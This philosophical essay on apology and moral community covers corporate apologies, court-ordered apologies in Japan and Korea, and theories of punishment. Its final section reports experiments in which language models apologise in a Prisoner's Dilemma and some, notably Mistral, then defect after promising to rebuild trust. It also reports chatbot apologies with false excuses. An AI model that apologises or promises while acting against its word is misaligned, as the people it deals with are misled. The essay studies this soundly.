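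The evidence about Mitsubishi is mixed by Acme's standards. The company admitted specific failures and promised they wouldn't recur. It gave $50,000 to a museum, which came to about $56 for each of the nearly 900 Americans who had worked in its mines. It also asked for acceptance in advance. Helmreich argues that a wrongdoer who apologises puts himself in the victim's hands, and Mitsubishi reduced that risk as far as it could. Björnsson and Hess would allow a concern for image to affect how a company apologises, as long as it isn't the basic reason for apologising. Thirteen other companies didn't respond to the same letter, so concern for its image probably didn't force Mitsubishi to answer.

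### Anger at an oil company

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP operated, killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. David Shoemaker was living in New Orleans, where people were furious but had nowhere to direct their anger. Some boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott mostly hurt small business owners.

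Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, thinks this frustration reflects a paradox. Companies seem to deserve blame, yet directing angry blame at them seems to make no sense. He asks whether a company can take part in the ordinary exchanges in which people blame and forgive one another, leaving aside criminal and civil liability.

His argument that companies can deserve blame comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who showed that a group can reach a decision none of its members supports. Suppose an oil company's policy is to drill whenever a well has passed its tests, the crew is ready and the weather is safe. Three directors vote on each condition.

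| | Has the well passed? | Is the crew ready? | Is the weather safe? | Own view on drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company drills, although all three directors think it shouldn't. It could let them vote directly on drilling, but then its decision would contradict its stated policy and findings. Companies need to be consistent over time so that others can deal with them, which gives them good reason to follow the votes on the conditions. If the well explodes, the decision to drill belongs to the company in a way that it doesn't belong to any director. One might still blame the directors for not speaking up when they saw the result, but that is a different failure from wanting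 to drill.

Shoemaker's argument that we can't angrily blame a company starts from forgiveness. He reports that psychologists have found sincere remorse to be by far the best predictor of whether people give up their anger. Apologies, compensation and promises to change count mainly as signs of remorse, and people tend to withdraw their forgiveness if they discover that the signs were false. He describes remorse as a "pained empathic acknowledgment" of what one did, seen from the victim's point of view. Here he disagrees with Björnsson and Hess. He is willing to grant that a company may have something that functions as guilt, because guilt moves people to change their ways and make amends. But he thinks the point of remorse is to see what the other person went through, and that nothing else can replace this. If we demand remorse when we angrily blame someone, then we can't blame a company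 this way without demanding something it can't give.

One way to avoid the paradox is to say, as Hieronymi and others do, that blame is a form of protest. An enslaved man can fittingly protest against a slaveholder who will never listen, and we could protest against BP in the same way. Shoemaker accepts protest as one kind of blame, but not as the only kind. If the slaveholder suddenly saw what he had done and was horrified, we would think the enslaved man's blame had achieved something that protest alone had not.

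Shoemaker's own solution is that companies are responsible in the sense of being answerable, because they can judge reasons, make decisions and explain them. We can therefore fittingly disapprove of what they do and protest against it. But they can't empathise, so they aren't accountable in his sense of the word, and resentment doesn't fit them.

Björnsson put a case to Shoemaker in which BP replies personally to an angry letter. The company shows that it understands the outrage, investigates thoroughly, repairs what it can, and meets regularly to consider what it should have done differently. None of this is merely for show. Björnsson asked what more anyone could want. Shoemaker answered that BP would have satisfied a protester, but that someone who wondered whether BP was sincere would find nothing further to discover. He thinks there is no fact about what a company felt, as there would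 be with a person.

Shoemaker then weakens his position considerably by conceding that people may want sincerity, and that remorse may be only how human beings show it. In that case, a company could bind itself in advance to a response that takes effect automatically whenever it does wrong, and that is burdensome enough to convince people it is sincere. He thinks this could make companies accountable to some extent, and that we may even have an obligation to make them so.

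Shoemaker also uses "accountable" more narrowly than most people would. Someone who protests against BP is demanding that it stop and put things right, and BP can respond to that demand. In this wider sense, the company Shoemaker calls answerable is already largely accountable. But it can't give an angry person the kind of acknowledgement that would normally end the anger.

### What would show that a company wasn't sorry

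If there is no fact about what a company feels, people need another way to tell whether its apology is sincere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that a collective apology is sincere if the right things follow it, such as changed practices, compensation or memorials. The person who delivers it needs authority to speak for the group. The entry also reports the complaint that such apologies let leaders look virtuous without giving anything up, which is a reason to look at what follows them.

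Mitsubishi's promise never to do it again is hard to test in this way because a modern manufacturer of cement and car parts has no opportunity to use prisoners of war. Its treatment of other people its predecessor forced to work would be more informative.

In *Rights and Duties of Apology*, Cohen (2024) thinks that feelings matter too. In June 2024, at a congressional subcommittee hearing on Boeing's safety record, the company's chief executive, David Calhoun, stood, turned to the families of people who had died in Boeing crashes, and apologised for the grief the company had caused. Cohen holds that Boeing itself was apologising, and that Calhoun's apparent remorse was at least part of Boeing's remorse. He doesn't believe in a corporate mind beyond the people in the company. A full account of Boeing's remorse would be a long and complicated set of statements about those people's feelings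 and roles.

That account allows for evidence against Boeing's remorse. Cohen suggests that the company's claim to remorse would fail if Calhoun were secretly delighted by the deaths, if most shareholders didn't care about safety, or if factory workers were betting on how many passengers would die in the planes they built. Somebody could discover these facts, so Cohen has an answer to Shoemaker's claim that there would be nothing to find out. Shoemaker could reply that they are facts about people and he was asking about the company.

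Cohen's examples also differ in how much they would count against Boeing's apology. If Calhoun were secretly delighted but Boeing rebuilt its safety procedures and kept to them, the families would have good reason to despise Calhoun but less reason to say that Boeing hadn't meant its apology. The workers' bets would count more, because people who joke about crashes may tighten bolts carelessly. So feelings in a company matter partly as evidence of what it will do, but they also matter to the people who receive the apology. If Murphy had learned that the seven executives laughed about him in the lift, he would have felt cheated even if the company had doubled its donation.

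### If companies are members, and if they are not

People already treat companies as more than things to manage. In the Congressional Record, a senator applauds Mitsubishi Materials for its "courage and good corporate citizenship". In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm discuss David Dao, a doctor who suffered serious injuries in 2017 when security forcibly removed him from a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame him, and this denial of responsibility provoked even more outrage. Morrison and colleagues argue that a company is a moral agent only if people can hold reactive attitudes towards it, start a dialogue by expressing them, and get it to recognise their authority to complain. They leave open whether any company meets these conditions, but the conditions concern how a company treats complaints, which it can change.

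If companies are members in this sense, the capacity to feel remorse isn't necessary for membership, because Mitsubishi has no such capacity. LeBar could answer that it has the capacity through its executives. But then the requirement is only that somebody can feel remorse on a member's behalf, which is much weaker than requiring that members can feel it themselves. The case doesn't count against requiring an apology, since Mitsubishi was able to apologise and did. It gives some support to requiring that members can own their failures, because the company's lawyers had refused to admit to the forced labour, and Kimura's admission made the meeting more than a ceremony.

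If companies aren't members, we can't learn from this case whether members need remorse. We can still manage companies with laws and penalties. BP, for example, made criminal and civil payments of more than $42 billion. But we would have to say that Murphy accepted an apology from seven men who had done nothing to him, and that the prisoners had spent 70 years waiting for an answer from something that couldn't owe them one. And when a company makes a decision that none of its directors wanted, the victims might have nobody to hold accountable.

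I think it is more plausible that companies are accountable but lack full standing in the moral community. This is close to the second-class membership that LeBar wanted to avoid, because he feared what it would mean for people who can't feel guilt. But such people have claims on the rest of us because they can suffer and have lives of their own. Those claims don't depend on what they feel after wronging someone, so we can deny a company full standing for its lack of feeling without taking anything away from these people.

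## Court-ordered apologies in Japan and South Korea

Mitsubishi chose to apologise to James Murphy, but some courts can order an apology, usually from someone who has defamed another person. Japan's Supreme Court allowed such orders in 1956, and South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1991. Both courts had to decide what the law may do with people who refuse to apologise, so their decisions help show whether people who refuse lose their membership in a normative practice.

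### A candidate who still believed his accusation

Before Japan's general election of October 1952, a candidate accused a former public official of corruption, first in a broadcast and then in a newspaper. The official sued. The lower courts found the accusation groundless and ordered the candidate to publish a notice addressed to the official. The notice stated that the broadcast and the article were untrue and had injured his reputation and caused him trouble, and it ended with an apology. The courts relied on Article 723 of the Civil Code, which lets them order suitable measures to restore a person's reputation. The candidate still believed that he had told the truth for the public's good, and he appealed, arguing that the order violated the freedom of conscience protected by Article 19 of the constitution.

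The Supreme Court of Japan upheld the order by thirteen votes to two. The majority accepted that some ordered apologies might disregard a defendant's personality or unduly restrict his conscience. But it held that this notice only stated the truth about what had happened and expressed an apology, which amounted to announcing that the accusation was false and improper. If the candidate refused to publish the notice, the court could have someone else place it in the newspaper in his name.

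Chief Justice Tanaka agreed with the result but thought the majority should first have settled what Article 19 protects. In his view, it protects religious faith, world views and convictions, but not the moral reflection behind a sincere apology. He thought it desirable for the candidate to reflect, but said the law requires only outward compliance. Otherwise, he argued, the state couldn't punish people who break the law out of conviction, or enforce debts that people pay unwillingly. He added that even an insincere apology is useful to the victim, because reputation depends on what society thinks.

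Justice Fujita dissented, comparing the order to the old practice of making people tread on Christian images to show that they weren't believers. He argued that freedom of conscience includes the freedom not to express a moral judgement, and that the order violated this freedom whether or not it was enforced.

Justice Tarumi, the other dissenter, would have kept most of the notice. He thought a court could make the candidate state that his accusation was untrue and harmful, since the law can establish both. But someone who apologises also admits that he acted wrongly, and sometimes that his beliefs or his character were at fault. Tarumi thought such an admission had value only if it came from within, so he would have removed the heading "apology" and the closing words.

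Justice Irie voted with the majority on the unusual ground that the court could issue the order but never enforce it, and that the candidate's conscience was therefore safe. Irie reasoned that if the notice were published against the candidate's will, readers would assume the candidate meant it, and the state would have attributed a moral judgement to him. Irie preferred remedies that avoid this, such as printing the court's judgment at the defamer's expense.

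The judges were in effect choosing between notices that make the defamer say more and more.

| What the newspaper prints | What the defamer has to say |
|---|---|
| The court's judgment | Nothing |
| A retraction | He withdraws the accusation |
| The notice as Tarumi would have cut it | The accusation was untrue, injured the official's reputation and caused him trouble |
| The notice as ordered | All of this, and that he apologises |

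Tanaka objected that a man who is sure of his accusation will find a retraction as hard to accept as an apology. This is a good argument against Tarumi, whose shortened notice still requires the candidate to call his accusation untrue when he believes it. It is weaker against a plain retraction, because on Brandom's model of scorekeeping a speaker can withdraw a claim without asserting the opposite. The candidate could do that honestly while privately thinking he was right.

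### The Korean ruling and the law since

South Korean courts had used a similar provision of their Civil Act to order apologies. The publisher of the newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo* challenged the practice after a claim over an article in one of its magazines. In April 1991 the Constitutional Court held that the "suitable measures" in the provision could not include an apology. It reasoned that such an order makes people present something as their conscience when it isn't, which violates freedom of conscience and the right to one's own personality. When a company is ordered to apologize, it thought, the burden falls on the conscience of the company's representative. Like Irie, the court pointed to other remedies, including a retraction and publication of the judgment.

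Choi (2000), in *Freedom of Conscience and the Court-Ordered Apology for Defamatory Remarks*, argues that the court was wrong to rely on freedom of conscience and should have considered the chilling effect of such orders on the press. He also stresses how much apologies matter in Korean society. His criticism suits a publisher, which has a more obvious interest in press freedom than in conscience, but it suits the Japanese candidate less well because he objected to professing something he didn't believe.

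Both rulings still appear to be in force. The Supreme Court of Japan reaffirmed its position in a case about a 1963 newspaper report, and Irie again rejected the majority's reasoning. People were still suing for published apologies decades later. One such claim, in the court's *Judgment concerning whether a presentation of a legal view* (2004), depended on the difference between fact and opinion.

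South Korea's Constitutional Court has also ruled against apologies ordered by the broadcasting regulator and by a body that reviews election news. But in February 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court*, it rejected a complaint by two pupils whose school authorities had required them to write apologies to the children they had bullied. The court accepted these apologies as an educational measure.

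Taiwan has moved from roughly the Japanese position to roughly the Korean one. The Judicial Yuan's *司法院釋字第六五六號解釋* (2009), a constitutional interpretation, allowed courts to order apologies that weren't self-humiliating. The Taiwan Constitutional Court's *111年憲判字第2號* (2022) reversed this, relying on freedom of speech as well as freedom of thought.

### What readers learn from an ordered apology

Suppose the candidate's notice had carried the line "published by order of the court". Readers would still have learned that the accusation was false, and the official could have shown the page to anyone who repeated it. Other candidates would have been reminded that they can't accuse people of corruption without evidence. These effects all come from the court's authority, so a printed judgment would achieve them equally well, and readers would have learned nothing from the words "I apologise" except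 that the candidate had lost.

The official might have wanted those words anyway. If a man has called you corrupt on the radio, it may be satisfying to see him apologize in the newspaper, even if everyone knows he had no choice. But much of that satisfaction comes from seeing him humbled, and the majority itself thought an order could go too far in humbling someone.

Without the extra line, the notice might do more for the official's reputation. Tarumi expected most readers to assume that the candidate had apologised voluntarily. They would then have thought better of the official partly because they were mistaken about what the candidate believed. So Tanaka is right that an insincere apology can help a victim, but the apology adds most to a printed judgment when readers don't know that a court ordered it.

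With or without the line, the official couldn't get from the notice what Ruth wanted from Tom. The candidate hadn't renounced his accusation, so on Hieronymi's account the official would still have had something to protest against. If the candidate had announced the next day that he had been right all along, the official might have sued again but could hardly have accused him of going back on his word. If somebody else had placed the notice for him, the candidate wouldn't have apologised at all, because an apology has to be made by the offender.

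### Punishment as the apology an offender owes

An ordered apology therefore expresses the court's view of the wrong better than the wrongdoer's. Bennett turns this into a theory of criminal punishment in his book *The Apology Ritual* (2008). He summarises the theory and answers his critics in a symposium on the book, *The Apology Ritual* (Maraguat, Bennett and colleagues, 2012).

Suppose Oscar wrecks a village hall for fun. Bennett first argues that if a state took no action against people like Oscar, it wouldn't be treating the rule against wrecking halls as binding, even if it announced that doing so is wrong. The state has to condemn what he did in a fitting way.

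Bennett starts from ordinary life, where we judge how sorry people are partly by what they are willing to take on. If Oscar offered the villagers a box of chocolates, they would think he hadn't understood what he had done. A properly sorry person would want to do something burdensome in proportion to the wrong, on top of paying for the damage. Bennett calls this penitential amends. A court can therefore express how serious the offence was by imposing what a properly sorry offender would have done willingly, perhaps 150 hours of work on public buildings.

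Oscar can do all 150 hours in a foul temper. The court has still condemned the offence, and once he finishes, the state must restore his full rights whatever he thinks. This is why Bennett calls the process a ritual. In an earlier paper, *Taking the Sincerity Out of Saying Sorry* (2006), Bennett worried that an offender meeting his victim may have to make an apology he doesn't believe in to escape something worse. Bennett finds this humiliating and offers the ritual as a way to avoid it.

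Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, accepts much of this but thinks Bennett is wrong to speak of "imposing" amends. A court can take damages straight from Oscar's bank account, because what matters is that he bears the cost, but it can't take an apology from him that way. Duff allows that Oscar has gone through the ritual even if he turns up and does the work only because he fears something worse. But if officers just lock him up, he hasn't apologised or made amends, even ritually.

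Duff prefers to see punishment as communication, which seeks a reply. At trial, the court calls on Oscar to answer the charge, and if it convicts him, it asks him to accept its judgement as his own. The sentence is then meant to make him face what he did. If he comes to see that he did wrong, he can use the same 150 hours to say so to his fellow citizens. Duff thinks the attempt is justified even if Oscar never sees this, because it treats him as someone who can understand reasons.

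Bennett replies that he never meant that imposed amends are real amends. The court imposes what would have been amends had Oscar chosen them, to show how sorry he ought to be. Bennett also asks why anyone seeking repentance would choose punishment, when a long talk with the villagers might work better. He adds that if one offender repents after a week and another needs ten years, it is hard to see why the sentence should match the offence. This last point is less damaging than it looks, since Duff could say that the court must also use the sentence to show Oscar how serious his offence was, and an excessive sentence would overstate it.

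### Whether this asks too much of conscience

The legal philosopher Juan Manuel Pérez Bermejo, another contributor to the symposium, thinks the law should leave inner attitudes alone. It requires people to act in certain ways, but not to do so for the right reasons or to feel guilty when they fail. He points out that some offenders are unable to feel sorry, and others have no reason to, such as a doctor who performs an illegal abortion on moral grounds. A theory built around sincere apology doesn't seem to apply sensibly to either group.

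This affects Duff more than Bennett, because Duff thinks punishment should aim to bring the doctor to repent. Duff replies that the state shouldn't pry into whether offenders accept their punishment in the right spirit. It may try to persuade the doctor, but she remains free to disagree. Bennett goes further, since on his account the state doesn't aim to change her mind at all. He discusses a similar case, in which a doctor is convicted of murder for helping a suffering patient to die, and argues that a decent state shouldn't make her choose between lying about her deepest beliefs and suffering for her honesty.

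José Luis Martí, who also contributed, thinks Bennett protects conscience but sacrifices what makes apology valuable. Martí teaches his three-year-old son that saying sorry is worth something only if he means it. He doesn't want courts to force apologies, but he thinks they could welcome sincere ones, for instance by giving a shorter sentence. Bennett admits that he hasn't settled whether remorse should count in an offender's favour. If it does, the doctor is again under pressure to pretend to feel it.

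Bennett's concern for honesty counts against the Japanese notice more than against Oscar's sentence. Oscar can repair buildings for 150 hours without telling anyone he was wrong. The candidate's notice was written in the first person and contradicted the view he had stated publicly. So although Bennett models punishment on apology, his reasons for making it a ritual support the Korean court.

### Refusing to apologise

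In the Japanese case, everyone treated the candidate as bound by the rule against false accusations. The official sued him, the courts weighed his defence and found against him, and even the two dissenters agreed that he had committed a wrong. Nobody suggested that his refusal to apologise put him outside the practice, and if it had, ordering him to make amends would have made no sense.

His refusal was also a way of taking part in the practice. He defended his accusation as true, rather than claiming that candidates may accuse people falsely. Others could assess that reason, and they rejected it. If he was sincere, publishing the notice willingly would have broken another norm, because he would have been asserting something he didn't believe. A candidate who admitted that he had lied and said it was nobody's business would have been a worse case, but the official could still have sued and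 blamed him.

Bennett and Duff explain why people who refuse to apologise remain members of the practice. For Duff, a trial includes the defendant because it treats him as answerable to his fellow citizens. Bennett holds that blame suits what he calls qualified practitioners, whom others can expect to recognise their responsibilities without guidance. He contrasts them with apprentices, who are still learning. This distinction also gives South Korea a reason to treat schoolchildren differently from publishers. A teacher who makes a child write an apology may be showing her how to answer to someone she has hurt, whereas an adult who refuses to write one usually already knows how.

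The Korean ruling supports the same conclusion about membership. Since 1991, South Korean courts have been unable to order defamers to apologise under the Civil Act, but victims can still sue, win damages and have the judgment published. The practice of holding people to the truth about one another has continued without compulsory apologies.

One could reply that ordering the candidate to apologise, and blaming him for refusing, made sense only because he was able to apologise. If so, members might still need the capacity to apologise.

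But ordering an apology doesn't always presuppose that the person can give one. Under the Japanese ruling, someone else could place the notice, so a court could have the order carried out even if the defendant had since fallen into a coma. Demanding an answer does presuppose that the person can reply, which is why many legal systems won't try a defendant who can't understand the charge. They don't first check whether he is capable of remorse. Bennett similarly requires that a responsible person be able to recognise that some acts are impermissible and to act accordingly.

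Anyone with these abilities can probably also apologise in the thin sense. If the candidate could understand why the official objected, and could admit that an accusation was false when the evidence convinced him, he could also tell the official that it was wrong to make it. So the reply may be right that members are generally able to apologise. But others can hold members to account because members can understand a complaint and answer it, and the ability to apologise comes with those abilities.

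## Language models that apologise without changing what they do

Readers could learn little from the Japanese candidate's notice about how he would behave in future, because a court had ordered it. People can learn more from an apology if the offender could have kept quiet and had to give something up to speak. Language models are a hard case for this idea because they can apologise while giving up almost nothing, and some apologise and then do the same thing again.

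### What it costs to say sorry

Suppose a decorator botches a kitchen and hopes the customer will hire him for the rest of the house. He will make £600 if he means to do the work properly, or £150 if he means to take a deposit and vanish. The customer can't tell which he intends, and what she learns from an apology depends on how much he has to pay to make it.

| Price of apologising | Decorator who would earn £600 honestly | Decorator who would make £150 by cheating | What the customer learns |
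|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | Apologises | Apologises | Nothing |
| £300 | Apologises | Stays silent | Anyone who apologises is honest |
| £700 | Stays silent | Stays silent | Nothing |

In general, a sacrifice separates sincere from insincere offenders if it outweighs what the insincere would gain by regaining trust but not what the sincere would gain.

Charging for apologies rarely separates honest people from cheats this cleanly. Suppose 100 decorators have botched a job, and half of them are honest. If apologies are free, all 100 apologise, and a customer who hears one should still think there is a 50% chance that the decorator is honest. If an apology costs £300, only the 50 honest ones apologise. But if ten of the cheats could steal £400 each, they would pay too, and the chance that an apology is honest would drop to 50 in 60, or about 83%. If cheats generally have more to gain than honest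 people, no price will exclude the cheats without also excluding the honest. Leon could hope for another £2,000 from Mrs Hall, while an honest neighbour might value her trust at £200, so Leon would pay any price the neighbour would.

Even a price that perfectly separates offenders who mean to do better from those who don't can't show what an offender thinks of his mistake. A decorator who privately blames the plaster will pay £300 to win £600 of work just as readily as one who knows he rushed. The customer learns that he means to do the next job properly, but not whether he thinks the failure was his fault.

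Ohtsubo and Watanabe found in 2009 that people perceived costlier apologies as more sincere, according to *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026). *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho, List and Muir, 2022) reports a field experiment with the ride-hailing company Uber. The researchers emailed riders whose trips had arrived late and compared how much the riders spent afterwards. Words alone did little to bring riders back, and repeated apologies could make things worse. An apology with a coupon for a future ride worked better, but some riders may have come back for the discount without believing that Uber was sorry.

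### Apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether apologies from language models match what the models do next. They used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. The players received penalty points, so lower scores were better. In one version the penalties were:

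| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 points each | 10 for you, 0 for the other |
| You defect | 0 for you, 10 for the other | 6 points each |

Defecting gives a player fewer penalty points in that round, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 6 points each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Two other versions of the game changed some of the penalties but kept this conflict.

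The researchers gave the models an invented first round, telling each player, for instance, that it had defected while the other player cooperated. Each player then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, both players chose again. Some players also received a history describing the round before the invented one and who had apologised then. In a second experiment, a player that apologised could also compensate the other player by taking on some of its penalty points. The researchers ran every combination of conditions ten times, which gave 480 game records without a history, 7,680 with one and 480 with the option to compensate, or 8,640 in all.

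A player that has exploited the other has something to apologise for, while the exploited player doesn't. With a history, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed this distinction almost perfectly, apologising 95 and 97 percentage points more often when they were the exploiter than when they were exploited. On this evidence, they have much of the selectivity that Fleig-Goldstein asked for. Claude's gap was only 14 points, and Mistral apologised 11 points more often when the other player had exploited it.

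Claude's apologies depended heavily on who had apologised before. After exploiting the other player, it apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had. If you have just cheated someone, their failure to apologise last time doesn't reduce the apology you owe them, though people also get tired of always being the one to say sorry.

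The next table covers only players that had exploited the other player and then apologised. The first two rows come from the experiment with free apologies, and the rest come from the experiment in which players could pay.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | Claude | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologiser then cooperated | 96% | 99% | 73% | 48% |
| Exploited player then cooperated | 66% | 46% | 76% | 21% |
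| Apologiser paid compensation | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average payment, in points | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Apologiser cooperated after paying | 29 of 29 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 14 | 18 of 30 |
| Exploited player cooperated after the payment | 29 of 29 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 30 |

Claude's free apologies gave some indication of whether it would cooperate. After exploiting the other player, it cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. Mistral's apologies could be misleading. When both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time after apologising and 94% of the time when it hadn't. The reasons that players picked were no more reliable. When an exploiter said it wanted to repair trust, both players went on to cooperate in about 74% of Claude's games but only 23% of Mistral's.

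### Paying and then defecting

If compensation worked as a signal, players that paid should have been more likely to cooperate than players that only apologised. None of the four models clearly showed this pattern. GPT-5.5 paid in all but one game, so there was almost nothing to compare. Gemini cooperated in all 30 games, although it paid in only eight. Mistral always paid, yet cooperated in only 18 of its 30 games. Claude cooperated in five of the 14 games in which it paid, and in at least nine of the 16 in which it didn't. This difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though with so few games it could be chance.

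The players who received Gemini's apologies behaved as though payment were a sign of good faith. They cooperated all eight times that Gemini paid, and defected in 18 of the 22 games in which it only apologised. In one of those games, Gemini wrote that it couldn't take on extra penalty points but was fully committed to cooperating. It did cooperate, and the other player defected. These players were wrong to discount an apology without payment, since Gemini cooperated whether it paid or not. They may instead have been responding to fairness, since Gemini's average payment was five points, which splits the ten-point penalty equally.

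Payment might not sort language models as it sorts decorators, because £300 is a real loss to a decorator, whether or not he is honest, while the players' penalty points were a loss to the model only to the extent that it played along with the game. The points counted towards nothing, since each game ended after one more choice.

Some of the apparent bad faith may have been confusion. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and both Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed Option A as a way of cooperating. In the second experiment, Mistral apologised all 30 times after the other player had exploited it, encouraged both players to choose Option A to rebuild trust, and then chose Option A itself, as it had proposed. A person who did this might be lying or have misread the rules. Ufeoshi and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation fits the models.

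The paper lists other limits too. The players chose for themselves whether to apologise and how much to pay, so the comparisons don't show that an apology or a payment caused anything. Each model met only copies of itself, made a single choice afterwards and played one kind of game.

A further limit, and a more important one for membership, is that none of these players had really exploited anybody. The researchers told them that they had, so each apology was for something that had happened only in the story. Murphy accepted an apology from Mitsubishi executives who hadn't wronged him, but they spoke for a company that had, whereas here nobody had done the wrong. The experiments test whether models act as their apologies suggest they will, not whether a model can recognise its own failure and answer for it.

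### Whether a chatbot can apologise

Mistral apologised, promised to rebuild trust and then defected. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can produce the words of an apology but can't apologise. They would say that Mistral didn't break its word, because it had never given it.

The examples date from 2023 and 2024. One user began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that a wrong answer it had given "the other day" had cost the user $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been, so it was apologising for an answer it couldn't identify. Another user asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. It refused and gave excuses about copyright and neutrality. When the user said these made no sense, it admitted it shouldn't have made those claims.

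That last reply looks like a fairly good admission of fault, and Magnus and colleagues accept that it does more than the others. They give two arguments for the stronger conclusion. Neither relies on chatbots falling short of Smith's twelve-feature ideal, since ordinary human apologies fall short of it too.

Many philosophers think that asserting something requires beliefs and an intention to communicate, and that chatbots have neither. Others, such as Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have something like beliefs. But even a chatbot that could assert things might be unable to apologise, because an apology has to be about what the speaker did. A chatbot uses the word "I" because its training text is full of people using it, and repeating their sentences may not give it beliefs about itself. Similarly, a person who hears someone else say "I am angry"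 and repeats it doesn't come to believe that he himself is angry.

The second argument concerns moral agency. An apology can repair a relationship only if both sides recognise each other as agents who can deliberately change what they do. The chatbots of the time often kept no record once the user closed the window. They couldn't make plans or sustain a relationship, and they tended to apologise to anyone who complained, with or without good reason. Even if a chatbot did better after an apology, the improvement wouldn't reflect a change of heart expressed in the apology.

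Several of these premises described the products available at the time. Magnus and colleagues noted that better versions already carried information from one conversation to the next. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes newer AI agents that combine a language model with software for memory, planning and tool use, and that can pursue a complex task over a long period. Not all models apologise indiscriminately, either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely apologised when the other player was at fault, but the prompt specified who had done what. A chatbot facing an angry user has a harder task because it has to work out whether the complaint is justified.

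The premise about "I" is weaker than it looks, although it doesn't depend on memory. Children also learn the word by hearing other people use it about themselves, and they still form beliefs about themselves. To form such beliefs, a speaker has to be able to tell its own acts from other people's. A system that keeps a log of its own actions has the information it would need to do this, although a log isn't a belief.

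The remaining claim, about a change of heart, is the hardest to answer. Suppose an assistant with a memory plans a dinner and overlooks a guest's nut allergy. When the guest complains, it says "I missed that, and I apologise", and saves a note to check every menu for allergies. A month later it plans another dinner, reads the note and checks the menu. The guest's complaint led to both the apology and the later check, whereas a chatbot's apology in 2024 could have had no connection to what it did in later conversations.

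Anyone who denies that a saved note is a decision has to explain what a decision includes that the note and the changed conduct leave out. If they say the assistant would ignore the note as soon as a user found the checks annoying, somebody can test that. If they say a pang of feeling is missing, they assume that an apology needs remorse, which is the point in dispute. Magnus and colleagues come close to assuming this when they predict that even much better chatbots won't be agents "genuinely experiencing remorse or taking responsibility". They conflate remorse with taking responsibility, which Irene, the doctor who rejects guilt, treats as separate.

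Magnus and colleagues also ask whether users might pretend that chatbots apologise. Pretending works well enough for assertions, since a user who treats a chatbot's sentence "The museum closes at five" as someone's claim can learn something about the museum. If she treats "I'm sorry" as a real apology, she only imagines something about the chatbot. But they allow that apologies would become informative if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. By that standard, GPT-5.5's apologies are already useful to the other player, because they show that it has registered who exploited whom and are nearly always followed by cooperation.

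### Owning an action without feeling anything

A more general argument would rule out apologies from today's models, however selective those apologies became. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that systems built on the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, can't be morally responsible for what they produce. In Keshet's view, only an agent with commitments can be responsible, and such an agent must be able to treat its actions as its own. For example, it can acknowledge or repudiate breaking a promise because it understands that it was bound to keep it.

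The agent's thoughts must also mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are similar. At each step the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, and a partly random procedure picks one, so the output may differ between runs without the model having chosen anything. In one conversation it may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, and it has no way to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

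On this view, a model that apologises does not disown anything, because it never owned anything. Fenoglio reached a similar conclusion by treating membership as a social position, whereas Keshet argues from how the models work.

Randomness matters less to the argument than the paper's title suggests. If developers set a model always to pick the most probable word, it would give the same answer every time, and nobody would think it any more or less responsible. The argument depends on the claim that a model's words mean nothing to the model. Keshet supports this claim partly by describing training as predicting the next word in human text, and says that models don't sample their own outputs while learning. That describes only the first stage of training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and the training rewards the better ones. This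 doesn't show that the words mean anything to the model, but an argument from how models learn should take it into account.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar begin instead with what citizens need to live together on fair terms. They borrow from the political philosopher John Rawls the idea that a person is anyone with two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of one's own good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system could in principle be a person and a full member of society without any inner life.

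Rawls wanted citizens to act from principles of justice, and not merely in accordance with them, which seems to require the right inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls was trying to exclude the citizen who keeps to fair terms while they suit him and drops them once he has the upper hand. This citizen differs from a just one in how he would behave if circumstances changed. Researchers could test an AI system for this, for example by checking whether it respects the same principles in the majority and in the minority. The test resembles Fleig-Goldstein's test for commitment, and a player that apologises for exploiting someone and then cooperates half the time would do badly on it.

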